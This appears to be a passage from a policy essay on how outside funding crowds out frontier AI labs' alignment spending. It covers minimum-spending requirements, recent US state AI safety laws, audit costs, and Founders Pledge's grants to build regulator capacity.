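A law can require work that a lab would otherwise leave to outsiders. Suppose that in the simplest lab model a law made the lab spend at least $70 million on alignment research. With $40 million of outside money, the lab would cut its spending from $100 million to $70 million instead of $60 million, so the crowd-out rate would fall from 1 to 0.75. With $150 million of outside money, the lab would spend $70 million instead of nothing, and the rate would fall from 0.67 to 0.2.

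No American state has set a minimum amount of money, staff or computing power that labs must devote to alignment research. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report critical incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

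Outside money can't remove the duties, but it can make them cheaper to meet. If a philanthropy paid for testing software that cut the cost of a required audit from $5 million to $3 million, the lab would save $2 million and the public would get the same audit. In a study of budgets, the saving would count as crowding out. The cheaper audit could still be an improvement if the software made it more thorough, or if regulators demanded more because compliance cost less.

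Labs might also meet such requirements without doing any new alignment research. A lab can write a modest framework and pay an auditor to confirm that the lab follows it. Whether the requirements lead to more research depends on what the audit examines and whether anyone notices when a lab's response is weak.

Founders Pledge, which advises donors and makes grants, says that the bodies responsible for testing frontier models in the US, UK and EU need outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. It argues that without good tests, legal requirements produce only the appearance of safety. It made five grants in the first half of 2026, partly to give regulators more capacity.
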